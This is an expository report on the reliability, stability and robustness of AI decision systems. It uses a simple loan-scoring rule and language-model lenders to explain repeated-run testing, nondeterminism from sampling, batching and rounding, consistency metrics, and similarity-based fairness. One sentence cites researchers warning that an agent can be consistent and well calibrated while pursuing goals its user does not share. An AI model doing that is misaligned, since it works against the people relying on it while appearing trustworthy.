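# Reliability, Stability and Robustness as Grounds for Trusting AI Decisions

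## What it means for an AI decision to be reliable, stable or robust

An AI decision system takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, a complaint about a bank or a patient's record, and returns a decision about it. Lenders have scored applicants with simple formulas for decades, and organisations now also give such files to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. People rely on these systems repeatedly, so one good decision is weak evidence that a system can be trusted. It also matters whether the system would return the same decision on the same file tomorrow, treat nearly identical files alike, and cope with bad data or an applicant who is trying to game it. Researchers and engineers call these properties reliability, stability and robustness, but they disagree about which name belongs to which property.

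### A small loan rule

In mathematical terms a decision system is a function: a case x goes in and a decision D(x) comes out. Many systems get there in two steps, by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three facts:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.1 × years in job − 1.5

Income is in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on repaying debts. The lender approves any score of 0 or above. One applicant, written as (40, 25, 4), earns 40,000 a year, has a debt ratio of 25% and has held the same job for four years. The score is 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the lender refuses the application.

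The decision boundary is the line between refusals and approvals. Here it runs through all the cases that score exactly 0. A case's margin is its distance from the boundary. This applicant's margin is small, since another 2,000 of income would have changed the decision. Real credit scoring uses many more facts, but anyone can check this rule by hand.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model, which receives the same three figures, the applicant's covering letter and an instruction to answer "approve" or "refuse". Language models usually produce text by drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the model may approve an application in one run (one execution of the system on one case) and refuse it in the next. We therefore describe the system by a probability of approval, p(x, c), instead of a single D(x). Here x is the file and c is everything else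 that could affect the outcome, including the model version, the settings, any tools the model can call and the computing environment. Together, x and c make up the circumstances of a decision. The probability p is always 0 or 1 for the formula, but can be anything in between for the language model.

### Three definitions

**Reliability**, in the narrow sense, means that the same case in the same circumstances gets the same decision each time. If a model approves a given file with probability p, two independent runs both approve it with probability p² and both refuse it with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they disagree, called a flip, is therefore 2p(1 − p). Reliability is perfect only when p is 0 or 1. A model that approves the file 90% of the time flips in 18% of pairs of runs, and one that approves it half the time flips in 50%.

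"The same circumstances" means those an operator can hold fixed, and reliability concerns the variation that remains. If everything were equal, including the random numbers and the order in which a processor performs additions, any program would repeat itself. Updating the model changes the circumstances, so agreement between the old model and the new one is a separate property, called version agreement.

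**Stability** means that cases with slight, ordinary differences get the same or nearly the same decision, so if x′ is close to x, then p(x′, c) is close to p(x, c). *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) defines this precisely for differences of wording: two requests with the same intent must produce distributions of responses within some small distance ε of each other. It also requires sensitivity, which means that requests with different intents must produce distributions more than ε apart. Sensitivity is needed because a system can be perfectly stable by giving every case the same decision, as a lender does who refuses every applicant.

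Two applications can differ slightly in their wording or in their facts, and the stability we can reasonably demand depends on which. If two letters state the same facts in different words, the right decision is the same for both, so it is reasonable to demand a steady decision everywhere, even near the boundary between approval and refusal. A small change in the facts can move an applicant across that boundary. With an income of 41,900 the applicant scores −0.005 and the lender refuses; with 42,000 the score is 0 and the lender approves. Every rule that approves some people and refuses others has such a boundary, however well it is designed. For small changes of fact, it is therefore reasonable to demand a steady score, or a steady decision away from the boundary.

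**Robustness** means that decisions stay sound under larger or adverse changes, such as faulty data, unfamiliar cases or deliberate manipulation. The decision itself may change, as long as it is still sound. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio is missing and the lender's software records the blank as zero. The score becomes 2.0 − 0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, and the lender approves the loan by a wide margin. The formula is still reliable, because it would return 0.9 every time, but an applicant who learned of the flaw could leave the box empty on purpose. A robust system would detect the blank and refer the file to a person instead of approving or declining the loan. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or escalates to human review. In notation, if A(x) is the set of responses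 that a competent loan officer would accept for the true case x, including referral, and x̃ is the damaged file, then D(x̃) should fall within A(x).

### How the properties come apart

A language model with its randomness switched off would have perfect reliability but poor stability if it refused an applicant's chatty letter every time and approved a formal letter with the same facts every time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives what looks like an example, in which an applicant asks for $73,937 to pay for a vacation. The model rejects the casually worded request and treats the vacation as a red flag, but approves the formal version on the grounds that the applicant's financial strength outweighs the concern.

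With only one answer to each letter, we can't tell whether the wording or chance made the difference. A model that ignored the wording and approved applications at random half the time would give mismatched answers to half of such pairs. The formal letter also mentions a family holiday, while the casual one mentions only the applicant, so the letters may differ in facts as well as style. The same work provides better evidence by averaging over many decisions. Google's model Gemma 3 12B favoured loan applications in proficient English by an average of 0.035 (n = 2,191), an effect far too consistent to be due to chance.

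Conversely, a model's decisions can vary between runs even when wording has no effect. Suppose the model approves our applicant's file with probability 0.7 whichever letter comes with it. Two runs will then disagree 42% of the time, whether they use the same letter or different ones. A tester who tried each letter once and got different decisions would be wrong to blame the wording.

Reliability and stability can both be measured on one system, as Priest (2026) showed in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Priest had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact, and then ran the results through three decision systems. One system, Jev, returns probabilities for three remedies: no action, a non-monetary remedy, or money. Priest compared pairs of Jev's outputs by total variation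 distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. The same text scored twice differed by 0.021 on average, and the most likely remedy changed in 2.5% of re-scorings. Two paraphrases differed by 0.091, about four times as much, so Jev was slightly unreliable and rather more unstable. Across all three systems, two versions of one complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. All three still responded to relevant facts, and changes to those facts moved the outcome at least 49 times as far as the largest average gap between styles of writing.

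Kunievsky and Evans offer a way to put the sources of variation on one scale. They split the total variance of a model's responses into a share that comes from differences of intent, a share from differences of phrasing within one intent, and a share that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. For the lender these are differences between applicants, between letters and between runs. Code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and take two applicants with two letters each:

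| | Approval probability, letter 1 | Approval probability, letter 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Applicant B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall approval rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 (36%) lies between applicants, 0.01 (4%) between letters from the same applicant, and 0.15 (60%) between runs on the same letter. This lender would gain almost nothing by requiring a standard form of letter, because most of the unwanted variation comes from repeated runs. Kunievsky and Evans ran experiments on five open models and found that intent accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the two smallest and around half in the three larger ones. Those experiments used numerical guessing tasks at a setting that leaves plenty of randomness in, so the figures are weak evidence about loans, although the method carries over well enough.

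A system can be consistent and still be wrong. If a programmer types +0.04 instead of −0.04, debt counts in an applicant's favour. Our applicant now scores 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.9 and gets the loan. The faulty formula is as reliable as the correct one, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the error. A small change in the debt ratio also changes the score by the same amount as before, but in the wrong direction. Kunievsky and Evans describe a model trained only on economic data from 2020 that gives the same outdated answer about 2023 however the question is phrased.

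### Rival definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "reliability" more broadly. Their standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The same wording appeared earlier, for the Internet of Things, in Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary that cites ISO/IEC 27000, a standard on information security, as its source. The formula with the wrong sign behaves consistently, so it is reliable in the narrow sense, but it is unreliable by this definition because nobody intended its results.

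Documents from the same standards committee differ on whether robustness is part of reliability. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on testing the robustness of neural networks, reports that ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. But ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024), a draft proposal for a further standard, states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. The quality model and the outline both separate correctness from reliability. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a site for software architects, the quality model treats functional correctness as a separate characteristic and had to loosen its definition because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

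Engineers mean something else again, and time is at the centre of it. Electropedia's *reliability* in the general engineering sense is the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The mathematics runs through the hazard rate z(t), the rate at which a system that has survived until time t fails at that moment. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in their encyclopaedia entry *Reliability*, give the link:

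R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ z(u) du)

Here R(t) is the probability of getting to time t without a failure. With a constant hazard rate z this is just e^(−zt).

The draft ISO/IEC outline describes a bank's software product whose business-rule engine had been extensively tested. Its measured probability of running for one hour without failure was 10⁻⁸, which at a constant rate means about 18 failures an hour. Its engineers then modelled what it would take to reach an 85% probability of running for 24 hours without failure, or roughly one failure in six days, and found 45 more potential failures to fix. A rule engine could return the same answer to the same input every time and still be this unreliable, because a failure in this sense is any departure from what the users require. For AI, those requirements are hard to state. As Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues note, AI systems often lack a clear specification,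 and a lender who refuses someone cannot tell at the time whether the refusal was a failure.

Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, use reliability as an umbrella term. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). Their definition of robustness includes handling rephrased instructions, which the definitions above count as stability, and excludes deliberate attacks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) distinguish stability from robustness by the cause of the disturbance. A stable model withstands small natural disturbances, such as sensor noise, while a robust one withstands disturbances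 that people create on purpose. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2023) comes close to reversing this. It defines stability broadly, as maintaining the intended function under a variety of conditions, and uses robustness for changes in the input. "Consistency" also varies in meaning, with one paper using it for sameness across runs and another for sameness across phrasings.

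| | Same case, run again | Small ordinary change | Larger or adverse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage from here on | reliability | stability | robustness |
| Rabanser and colleagues | consistency | robustness | robustness, attacks excluded |
| Rojat and colleagues | reproducibility | stability | robustness, if deliberate |
| Kunievsky and Evans | low residual uncertainty | consistency | no separate term |

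(Learning theorists also speak of stability, meaning how little a trained model changes when its training data change.)

This report uses "reliable" in the narrow sense given in the top row because broader definitions combine properties that need different tests, and a good result on one can then hide a bad result on another. The narrow sense can sound odd, since "reliable" is praise in ordinary speech and here it can describe a formula that rewards people for being in debt. The report gives broader senses their own names, such as "engineering reliability".

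### Why this bears on trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Wu, Li and Bouvry (2023) observe in *Survey of Trustworthy AI* that people often use the two words interchangeably. Researchers do it too. Rojat and colleagues, for example, adopt a definition of trustworthiness as confidence about whether a model will act as intended, which describes the user rather than the system.

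A person can trust an unreliable system or distrust a reliable one. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes trust as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it, which also depends on the person's goals, resources and appetite for risk. Two loan officers could look at the same excellent test results, and one might follow the system while the other declined to, even though the system is equally reliable for both.

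Psychologists and computer scientists measure trust mostly with questionnaires, many of which include items on consistency. Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published an early and influential one, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, in 2000. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reprints its 25 statements, which fall into five groups, including one on perceived reliability. Two of the five statements in that group are about consistency: that the system "responds the same way under the same conditions at different times", and that it analyses problems consistently. The other three are about whether it works properly and gives the advice a user needs. A later scale for human–robot trust, catalogued in HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), lists "consistent" and "predictable" with "reliable" and "someone you can count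 on".

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) adapted Madsen and Gregor's statements for decisions made with AI and kept two on reliability. The first, that the process "would always make the same recommendation under the same conditions", describes reliability in the narrow sense. The second, that its outcome would be consistent with decisions made for other people, is at least related to stability, though those people's cases need not be similar. The study collected 640 ratings from 320 participants, each of whom read one scenario about a prison sentence and one about a meal plan. Ratings of trust rose when the description included a model that people could inspect, or information about how its makers had trained and tested it.

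Those may be good reasons for trust, but the participants were rating paragraphs of text and could not have run a process twice to compare the results, so their answers record an expectation of consistency. Madsen and Gregor's scale goes further by giving users a higher score, in its "faith" group, for feeling certain that the system will solve a problem even when they have no reason to expect that it can. A high total on such a scale is good evidence that someone trusts the system, but poor evidence that the trust is justified. The questionnaires do establish that researchers consider consistency part of trust in a decision system, but finding out whether a given system is consistent requires testing it.

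Such tests are practical because they do not require anyone to know the right answer. A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns what a refused applicant would have done, but running the same file twice takes minutes. If a file has one right decision and the model approves it with probability 0.7, the model is wrong on that file at least 30% of the time, whichever decision is right. More generally, if the model approves a file with probability p, its error rate on that file is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. Repeated runs therefore give a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share, and they fear that organisations will treat a good reliability score as sufficient grounds for deployment.

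The floor assumes that there is one right decision. Our applicant's score of −0.1 is close enough to the boundary that a competent officer might defend either answer, so a flip would not necessarily be an error. The applicant could still reasonably object that the loan depended on a random draw. Priest, following Creel and Hellman, treats this kind of arbitrariness as a moral problem in its own right once a single system decides for very many people.

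## Testing whether the same case gets the same decision

A simple way to test reliability is to give the system the same case several times, keep everything else the same, and count how often the decision changes. The hard part is keeping everything else the same, because the output of a hosted language model depends on conditions its users cannot see, including how many other people are using it at that moment.

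### Running the test

The tester first fixes whatever the operator controls and records the rest. For the lender, this means the full text sent to the model, the model version, settings, tools, any documents the system looked up, and the time of each run. The record should include what the provider delivered as well as what the tester requested. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of how instructions affect models on scientific tasks, requested "minimal" thinking from a provider but kept receiving reasoning, so those runs could not show what the model does without reasoning.

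The tester then runs the whole system repeatedly, starting a fresh session each time and spreading the runs over different hours. If the live system searches for documents, each test run should search too. Only a change of decision counts as a flip, so two refusals worded differently count as the same decision.

Two runs can produce similar totals while deciding many individual cases differently. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records for a literature review. The model kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second. But 39 records passed only in the first run and 55 only in the second, so 94 decisions (8.3%) changed. A lender with a constant approval rate could be just as inconsistent in its decisions on individual applicants.

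When the decision flips between runs, the tester compares the log of a run that approved with the log of one that refused and finds the first point where they differ. That difference may not be the cause, so the tester freezes that part and repeats the test. If the flips stop once every run receives the same saved search results, the searches were causing them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what to freeze or replay at each layer of an agent, including the assembled prompt, the memory, the list of tools and the tools' replies.

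### Where the variation comes from

**Random sampling** is the most familiar source. A language model draws its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, after giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model answers our applicant in a single word, and at a temperature of 1 it gives "approve" a probability of 0.4 and "refuse" 0.6. At a temperature of 2 the chance of approval rises to 0.45. At 0.5 it falls to 0.31, and at 0.1 to under 2%. The formula breaks down at zero, where the software simply takes the token with the highest score, so the applicant should get a refusal every time.

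One randomly sampled action can change everything an agent does next. Hydari and Iqbal describe a hypothetical customer-service agent that has a 64% chance of starting by looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request.

**Rounding** can change a result even without sampling. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,004 each time and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors, the chips that run most language models, split long sums among many cores and then combine the parts, so the order of addition depends on how they split the sum.

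*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the common explanation for the resulting variation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. The routines that generate text do not usually depend on which core finishes first, and a processor that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

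The post attributes the differences to **batching** instead. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and its routines split their sums differently depending on batch size. Our applicant's file can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. The server would produce the same scores if all the same requests arrived together again, which no lender can arrange.

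**Cached computation** has a similar effect. Servers save their work on text they have already processed, such as the instructions at the start of every loan request, and they cut long texts into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on a widely used program for running language models, lists caching and batching among the reasons outputs vary at temperature zero. In its example of how chunking affects outputs, two 6,000-token documents arrive at a server that handles 8,192 tokens at a time. The first leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so where the server cuts the second document depends on the length of the first.

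These numerical differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have" at temperature zero. In one run it chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another it chose "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%. The tokens that follow then build on different text. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that all the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with one token and 8 with another.

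How much this matters depends on what one measures. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics contest, but only about 1 point on a much larger set of questions. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's probabilities shift noticeably when they are between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less when they are near 0 or 1. So rounding is mainly a threat in cases where the model gives substantial probability to more than one decision.

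**Searches and tool calls** add variation that numerical fixes cannot remove. An agent may search twice in one run and four times in the next, a web page may have changed, or a credit bureau's service may time out. Some of these are changes in circumstances rather than unreliability in the narrow sense, and the tester needs the log to tell them apart. The applicant experiences them all the same way, so it makes sense to test once with everything frozen and once with everything live.

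### Measuring it

Suppose the language model approves our applicant's file in 4 of 10 runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 6 contain two approvals and 15 contain two refusals. The pairwise agreement is therefore 21/45, or 0.47, and the flip rate is 0.53. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a study of an agent that gathers medical evidence, applies pairwise agreement to graded work. It calculates the share of questions on which two runs earn the same score, then averages that share over all pairs of runs.

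Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over tasks. If 4 runs out of 10 approve a case, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 whether approval or refusal is correct, since p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 give the same result. The scale runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a system that never varies. Apart from sampling error, the measure is a rescaling of pairwise agreement, because if two runs agree with probability a, then (2p − 1)² = 2a − 1. It overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2.

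Two further measures require knowing the right answer. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on planning and scheduling problems, reports both for k = 3 next to the ordinary single-run rate. Now take a file on which 5 of 6 runs were correct, so that pass@1 is 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes a correct run, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 choices avoid the wrong run, so pass^4 is 0.33. In general, with c correct runs out of n,

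pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48 instead of 0.33. That shortcut overestimates on average, and the size of the gap is a sign of how little six runs can establish.)

pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as programmers do when they run tests on code. A loan applicant normally gets one decision, so pass^k is closer to what the lender needs. But applicants can also apply again. If the model approves our applicant with probability 0.4 each time, four applications give an 87% chance of at least one approval, and the lender ends up rewarding persistence.

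These measures treat consistent failure very differently. Consider three lenders whose files each have one right decision:

| | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Outcome consistency | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of files, always wrong on the rest | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right 60% of the time on every file | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Always wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

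A lender that is always wrong gets a perfect score on pairwise agreement and outcome consistency. It gets zero on pass^k, but a low pass^k could come from either inconsistency or low accuracy, so it is best to report accuracy and agreement side by side.

Real systems can also be consistent while failing most of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks, succeeded in all eight on 10, and had mixed results on 35. Only a fifth of its runs succeeded, yet its outcome consistency must be at least 0.73, because the 93 tasks with the same result in all eight runs each score 1.

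### How many runs are enough

If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So after 300 trials without a flip, the 95% upper confidence limit on the flip rate is about 1%. In general, after n trials without a flip, that limit is roughly 3/n.

Here a trial is a pair of runs, so 300 trials take 600 runs. Ten runs can be paired in 45 ways, but those pairs don't count as 45 trials because they share runs. Running all 300 pairs on one file measures consistency only for that file. Running one pair on each of 300 randomly chosen files estimates the average across the lender's files, though that average could hide a few very erratic ones. Runs also need to be independent. If the tester sends them all in the same minute of light traffic, or if the provider returns a saved answer, the decisions will look more consistent than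 they are.

A few runs on one file show little about how consistently the model decides that case. If ten runs all refuse our applicant, the model could still have a 26% chance of approving in any given run, because ten refusals in a row would then have a probability of about 0.05 (0.74¹⁰). With only five refusals in five runs, that chance could be as high as 45%. If 4 of 10 runs approve, the result is compatible with a true approval rate from about 12% to 74%. Small numbers of runs per file are more useful for estimating averages over many files.

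### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, carried out the broadest study of this kind. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Those models do not offer the setting, so they ran at their defaults. In further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they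 were.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Accuracy climbed steadily over two years of releases, but the study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Most models handled tool failures well, but they differed greatly in their sensitivity to rewording. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

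Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the study's public summary, explains this by saying that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. That may be right, but some of the effect could come from how consistency is calculated. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. At 50% the score is 0, and at 90% it is 0.64 again, so a model that improves from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding will look less consistent partway through. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models appear more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they fail them every time.

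The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and language models graded safety. The researchers warn that temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to perform best. They also corrected a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation after an early preprint, so figures from that version may differ from the current ones. The laboratories have since released stronger models. Still, the gap between pass@k and pass^k does not depend on the formula for outcome consistency, and it is the more convincing result.

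A second study, *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026), tested an agent already in use at the software company Adobe that answers questions by searching product documentation. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the model, tools, documents and settings fixed, and checked whether the agent found the page known to contain the answer. The agent found that page at least once for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%. The single-run rate was 61.5%.

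The agent never found the page for 30.6% of questions and found it only sometimes for another 18.5%. About four in five of its misses came from the questions it always failed. Repeating the questions would expose the inconsistent results but not the consistent failures, which only someone with an answer key could detect.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the answers. The wording varied a lot while the meaning mostly stayed the same, but a language model acting as judge still rated 8,092 pairs of answers, about a quarter of the total, as not equivalent. In 43.9% of those pairs the two runs first diverged in their searches, and in 20.1% the first difference was the number of searches the agent launched at the start. Another 18% had followed the same steps and differed only in the final text. Most of these differed in completeness or were hard to classify, but 185 contained contradictory facts.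 For example, when asked about a type of workspace called a sandbox, one run answered that production sandboxes cannot be reset and another that they can, "with caution".

The percentages come from one system. An agent can answer correctly from a different page, the researchers did not compare the judge's decisions with human ones, and the breakdown of causes depends on the similarity thresholds they chose. Their suggestion to fix the search plan for each question sounds promising, but they have not yet tested it.

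### Remedies and their costs

**Batch-invariant computation** addresses the numerical causes by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower, because a fixed order can leave part of the chip idle when there are few requests. LMSYS built on Thinking Machines Lab's routines and in September 2025 reported tests with 50 trials per condition. In normal mode, one prompt produced up to 4 different outputs, and prompts that shared a long opening produced up to 18. In deterministic mode, every test produced exactly one. The average slowdown was 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Using 32-bit numbers also helps, but Fu and colleagues point out that it can double the memory a model needs.

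LMSYS also lets users fix the random seed, the starting point of the random-number generator, so that the same request gets the same random draws even at a higher temperature. A lender can use these methods only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers them, and they don't prevent differences caused by changing search results.

**Majority voting** needs no access to the server. The lender runs each file an odd number of times and takes the most common decision. If the model approves a file with probability 0.1, single decisions flip 18% of the time, while majorities of five flip 1.7% of the time. For our applicant, whose approval probability is 0.4, the flip rate falls only from 48% to 43%, and getting it down to 1% would take a majority of roughly 160 runs. Voting therefore works poorly on the files that flip most, where it is most needed. It also multiplies the cost of running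 the model by the number of votes, and it makes errors more frequent on files the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time on a file, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Using several different models could help, but Rabanser and colleagues caution that models often share training data and so make the same mistakes.

A lender can also use the same five runs to decide which files to send to a loan officer, by sending any with a split vote. Our applicant's file would get a split vote more than 91% of the time, so a loan officer would nearly always see it.

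**Stored decisions** are the easiest remedy. The lender saves the first decision and returns it whenever the identical file comes back. This guarantees the same decision each time, but our applicant would be stuck with whichever one happened to come first. It also fails as soon as anything in the file changes, even a space in the covering letter, unless the lender matches files on the underlying facts. The lender also has to clear the store when it changes its lending rules, or applicants will keep getting decisions made under the old ones.

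### Is separate measurement worth the trouble?

One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is always consistent, and high accuracy limits how often a model's decisions flip between runs on the same file. If each file has one right decision out of two and the model's overall accuracy is A, the average flip rate is at most 2A(1 − A), which is 18% at 90% accuracy and about 2% at 99%.

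Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that below it two equally accurate models can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can find and isolate, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Even at 99% accuracy, a lender with 100,000 applications could have anywhere from none to nearly 2,000 decisions that would change on a second run. A lender that cannot measure accuracy on the people it refuses also cannot rely on high accuracy as a substitute for counting changed decisions. Even the best models scored well below their single-try results when they had to be right every time in *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy.

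Another objection is that variation can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree that it is useful for brainstorming, where an assistant that always produced the same ideas would do poorly. They also let users drop measures that do not suit their purpose. An agent might also reasonably take different routes to the same answer. It is much harder to see how an applicant benefits if the decision on the same loan application varies.

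A more troubling version of this objection is that forcing a system to be deterministic hides variation without resolving it. At temperature zero, with batch-invariant routines, the model refuses our applicant in every run and passes any repetition test. It would do the same if the probability of approval were 0.001 instead of 0.4. Repeatability is still worth having because it lets an auditor reproduce the decision, but repeated runs no longer show that the decision was close.

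The lender can find out how close a decision was by testing the case repeatedly with sampling switched on, then switching it off to make the actual decision. Fu and colleagues suggest reading the token probabilities from a single run instead. That works best when the model answers in one word. If the model reasons at length first, its final word may have a probability near 100% even though an earlier step in the reasoning was nearly a tie. The lender would then have to check the probabilities along the whole chain or go back to repeated runs.

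## Testing whether similar cases get similar decisions

People who apply for a loan twice rarely send exactly the same file. They may have reworded the covering letter, or a small pay rise may have added 200 to their income. A stability test changes a file slightly, runs both versions and compares the decisions. Running the test is easy enough, but deciding beforehand which files should get the same decision is hard and requires knowledge of lending rather than software.

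### Choosing what counts as similar

Some changes to an application should not affect the decision. The lender can reorder the three facts, present them as a table or a sentence, or rephrase the letter, and the applicant's income and debts stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language software, calls a check of this kind an invariance test. Its directional expectation tests cover changes that should move the result a particular way. If income rises from 40,000 to 45,000 and nothing else changes, approval should become more likely, or at least no less likely. Such a test catches faults that invariance tests miss. The formula with the wrong sign on debt doesn't use the letter, so it passes every invariance test, but it fails a directional test because its score rises when the debt ratio does.

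People who know lending disagree about whether other changes should affect the decision, such as changing the loan's purpose to a holiday or filling the letter with spelling mistakes. The tester can measure the effect of these changes, but needs a lending policy to judge whether the effect is a fault. Writing that policy down before seeing the results is safer, because people can rationalise almost any result afterwards.

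The format of a loan application can affect a model's decision. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open language models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, writing the same facts as labelled fields, lists, web-page code or ordinary sentences. The format significantly changed both the models' accuracy and the gaps between men and women, and ordinary sentences did not consistently help. These models are old now, and with labelled fields none of them beat logistic regression, a standard formula fitted to past loans. The averages could also hide changes in individual decisions. If a model given a new format wrongly refused some applicants but correctly approved as many others it had previously refused, its accuracy would stay about the same.

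### A limit on how far decisions may differ

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a formula. Let M(x) be the probabilities that a system gives to each possible outcome for person x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If D is total variation distance, the measure Priest used on the complaints data, then for a yes/no decision it is just the difference between the two approval probabilities.

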